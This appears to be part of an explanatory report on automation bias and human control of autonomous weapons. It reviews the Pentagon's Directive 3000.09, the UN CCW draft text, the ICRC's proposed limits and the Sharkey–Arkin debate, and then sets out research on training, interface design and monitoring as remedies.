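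Officers who choose targets may not meet those conditions. They may never find out whether a building they approved for attack was a barracks. Patriot crews had little practice in recognising a friendly jet that the software had labelled as a missile. Sharkey's doubts about automatic reasoning are therefore more convincing for these jobs than for landing a plane on a familiar runway.

Experiments on people with military or flying experience have had mixed results. Professional pilots made automation errors in simulators, but West Point cadets resisted bad advice better than civilians did, and the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* leaned towards rejecting advice. Sharkey's guideline is meant to prevent uncritical acceptance, but a rule that only made officers more suspicious of software could lead them to reject good advice more often.

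### When there is no time to deliberate

Missile defence is the hardest case for Sharkey's conditions. If somebody had to deliberate about each incoming missile, some would land before they decided, and people on the ground would be hurt because of a rule meant to protect civilians.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons. It exempts some kinds, including systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships from attack, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

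Commanders can still decide beforehand whether to switch on the automatic mode, where it may fire, for how long and at what kinds of object. Diplomats discussed this possibility at the UN talks in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target.

Deciding in advance can make a software mistake less likely, though it can't correct one that happens later. For instance, the Army could have narrowed Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles before the war, when there was no time pressure. That would have required different expertise from the crew's, and people to ask in peacetime what else might match the criteria.

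### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It requires these weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive doesn't define "appropriate levels".

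The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment" requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then select and attack targets by itself. The term doesn't require manual control or a human in the loop. The directive therefore permits the fully autonomous attacks that Sharkey rejects, as long as a person used judgment in deploying the weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also notes that US policy doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

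A Department of Defense summary lists the directive's requirements, including lawful use and proof that the weapon performs reliably under realistic conditions, but the list doesn't mention automation bias. The directive does call for training and procedures, which could address this bias. Testing the weapon alone can't show whether its operators would notice its mistakes.

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no news of an update had appeared by early December.

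The Pentagon has already revised a separate document on how US forces pick targets. In the version approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But the systems the Pentagon foresees would move people from approving the machine's actions to watching them, a job Hawley doubts people can do well.

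The same document comes close to naming automation bias. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story, says the document warns forces against relying too heavily on AI results without human control. People whose job is to monitor the AI would probably struggle to follow that advice unless they also had time and evidence of their own.

### What the UN text requires

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians. An expert group spent three years on a text, and its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed for the use of these weapons to comply with international law.

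The draft is more specific than the US phrase. Under the draft, states should make sure that a human assesses the legal obligations, and that the people responsible can anticipate a weapon's effects and switch it off in time. They should also limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft does not require a person to approve each target, and it sets no minimum time for deliberation.

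Unlike the Pentagon's summary, the draft explicitly mentions automation bias. It says states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate" it "as much as possible". It also says they should provide interfaces that people can understand, and train operators in what the weapon can and can't do. The draft doesn't say which measures work or how a state would show that it had taken enough. Its "should" is also weaker than the "must" it uses for other duties.

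A bigger limitation is that the draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks a target "without intervention by a human operator". A person who has to approve each target does intervene, so the draft seems not to cover the kind of control that Sharkey most wants to expose as inadequate. It also seems not to cover software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to strike with ordinary missiles. The draft's clause on automation bias would apply mainly to commanders who trust an autonomous weapon enough to send it somewhere it doesn't work well.

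CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition that would include software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Cases like Minab would then be closer to being covered by the rules. The definition could also cover much ordinary planning software, so negotiators would have to decide how much a program may influence a decision before it counts as part of a weapon.

The expert group's chair told a later UN (2026) meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the agreed text was still not public a day after its adoption. In comments on the final draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the draft's references to preventing and mitigating bias, but did not specifically mention automation bias.

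The report then went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva in November. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). States instead gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, and The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules that nearly 100 states wanted.

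So the conference didn't settle what a human check must involve. Diplomats can accept the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" partly because they haven't agreed what it rules out, and that will remain the case until at least 2028.

### The case for a ban or strict control

Sharkey's case is strongest when a mistake by the machine would kill civilians and waiting would do little harm. A planned strike on a building usually meets both conditions. If people tend to accept what a program recommends, a commander who promises that "a human approves every target" is promising less than the public thinks. Requiring the human to know the area, look for contrary evidence and take time would at least make the promise meaningful.

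This position depends on people accepting bad recommendations and on deliberation catching them. There is plenty of evidence for the first but less evidence for the second. A state that adopted Sharkey's rule might gain very little if it gave its officers an extra hour with the same outdated file.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes limits that depend less on the operator's psychology. In a working paper for the talks, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, A News reports.

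These limits would protect the man shooting at the wolf even if nobody was watching the screen, because an autonomous weapon couldn't target him. They also allow missile defence. But they rely on software to distinguish a tank from a tractor, and they wouldn't have saved the Tornado, which the software misclassified as a missile. They also wouldn't cover human-approved strikes such as the one on Minab, which would remain subject to the existing law of war.

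### The case for machines over frightened soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite lesson from human weakness, arguing in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire while a target is uncertain, and it feels no fear or anger. He adds that it could avoid *scenario fulfilment*, in which people fit what they see to what they expect, an error he connects with the *Vincennes* disaster.

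That is close to the weakness Sharkey calls inventing causes and intentions. Sharkey and Arkin agree that people under pressure see threats that aren't there, but Sharkey wants to reduce the pressure, while Arkin wants to remove the person from the situation.

Arkin's argument depends on the claim that fear and anger make soldiers break the law. As evidence, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians. The survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy fighting could have caused both, but it makes the claim plausible.

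Research on automation bias also helps Arkin's argument, because removing the person who approves the machine's targets would lose little if that person adds little. Skitka's students fit this reasoning, since they did about as well overall as the aid would have done alone.

But Arkin's argument also depends on machines making fewer unlawful attacks than people do, and psychology can't show that they would. In 2016 Sharkey replied that nobody yet knew how to create the technology such arguments were about. AI has improved a great deal since, so the dispute is now about how particular weapons perform in particular places, including when people are surrendering or wounded.

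Fear also explains only some wrongful killings. Soldiers at a checkpoint may shoot out of fear when a car doesn't slow down, but the staff who planned the attack on Iran weren't under fire, and a fearless robot with the same target database would have attacked the same school. In the Patriot shootings the crews may well have been afraid, but the first error was in the software or the radar. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on such weapons until they can meet the legal standard, so his argument doesn't justify using one that hasn't met it.

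### The case for training, testing and better interfaces

Horowitz, Kahn and Cummings have each studied how people misuse automation, and their work suggests changing the conditions under which people use it. This approach has the advantage of applying to programs like Maven, which armies already use and are unlikely to give up. In their brief on automation bias, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita look for its causes in the user, the design of the system and the organisation around them, so they don't expect training alone to prevent it.

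A rule that relies on a human to check the weapon needs evidence that people can learn to tell good advice from bad, not just to accept less of it. Horowitz and Kahn's survey and Shaw and Nave's experiment with payment and feedback provide some. Skitka's results are less encouraging, because even students who had learned about automation errors still followed many false prompts.

A natural change to an interface is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two other designs with 199 people, who swapped ingredients to make meals healthier with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but didn't eliminate it. People also gave the worst ratings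 to the designs that helped most, which could lead a military customer to reject them.

Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for signs of disease in X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at judging when to follow its advice.

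The drone experiments suggest another limit to deciding first. Holbrook and colleagues' participants always identified the target before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. They had only a fading memory of what they had seen, whereas the radiologists could look at the X-ray again. Deciding first may therefore work best when the person can go back to the evidence. An officer also needs to be able to do this to overrule a targeting program for good reasons.

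Even an independent officer will find it hard to catch an error that rarely occurs. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. The group later found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards.

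Airports use a similar method, in which X-ray software sometimes adds a fake weapon to the image of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. An army could plant known errors in the same way, though it should do so in exercises, where they can't cause a real strike. Crews would get feedback that real strikes seldom provide, and the army would learn how many of the errors crews catch.

Such remedies also need people to run them. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft law that would make the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills, though it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the law. The Pentagon already has guidelines that call for real-time monitoring of its AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from 10 of the department's more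 than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The division that helps teach the guidelines was allowed to hire 10 people but had three in February.
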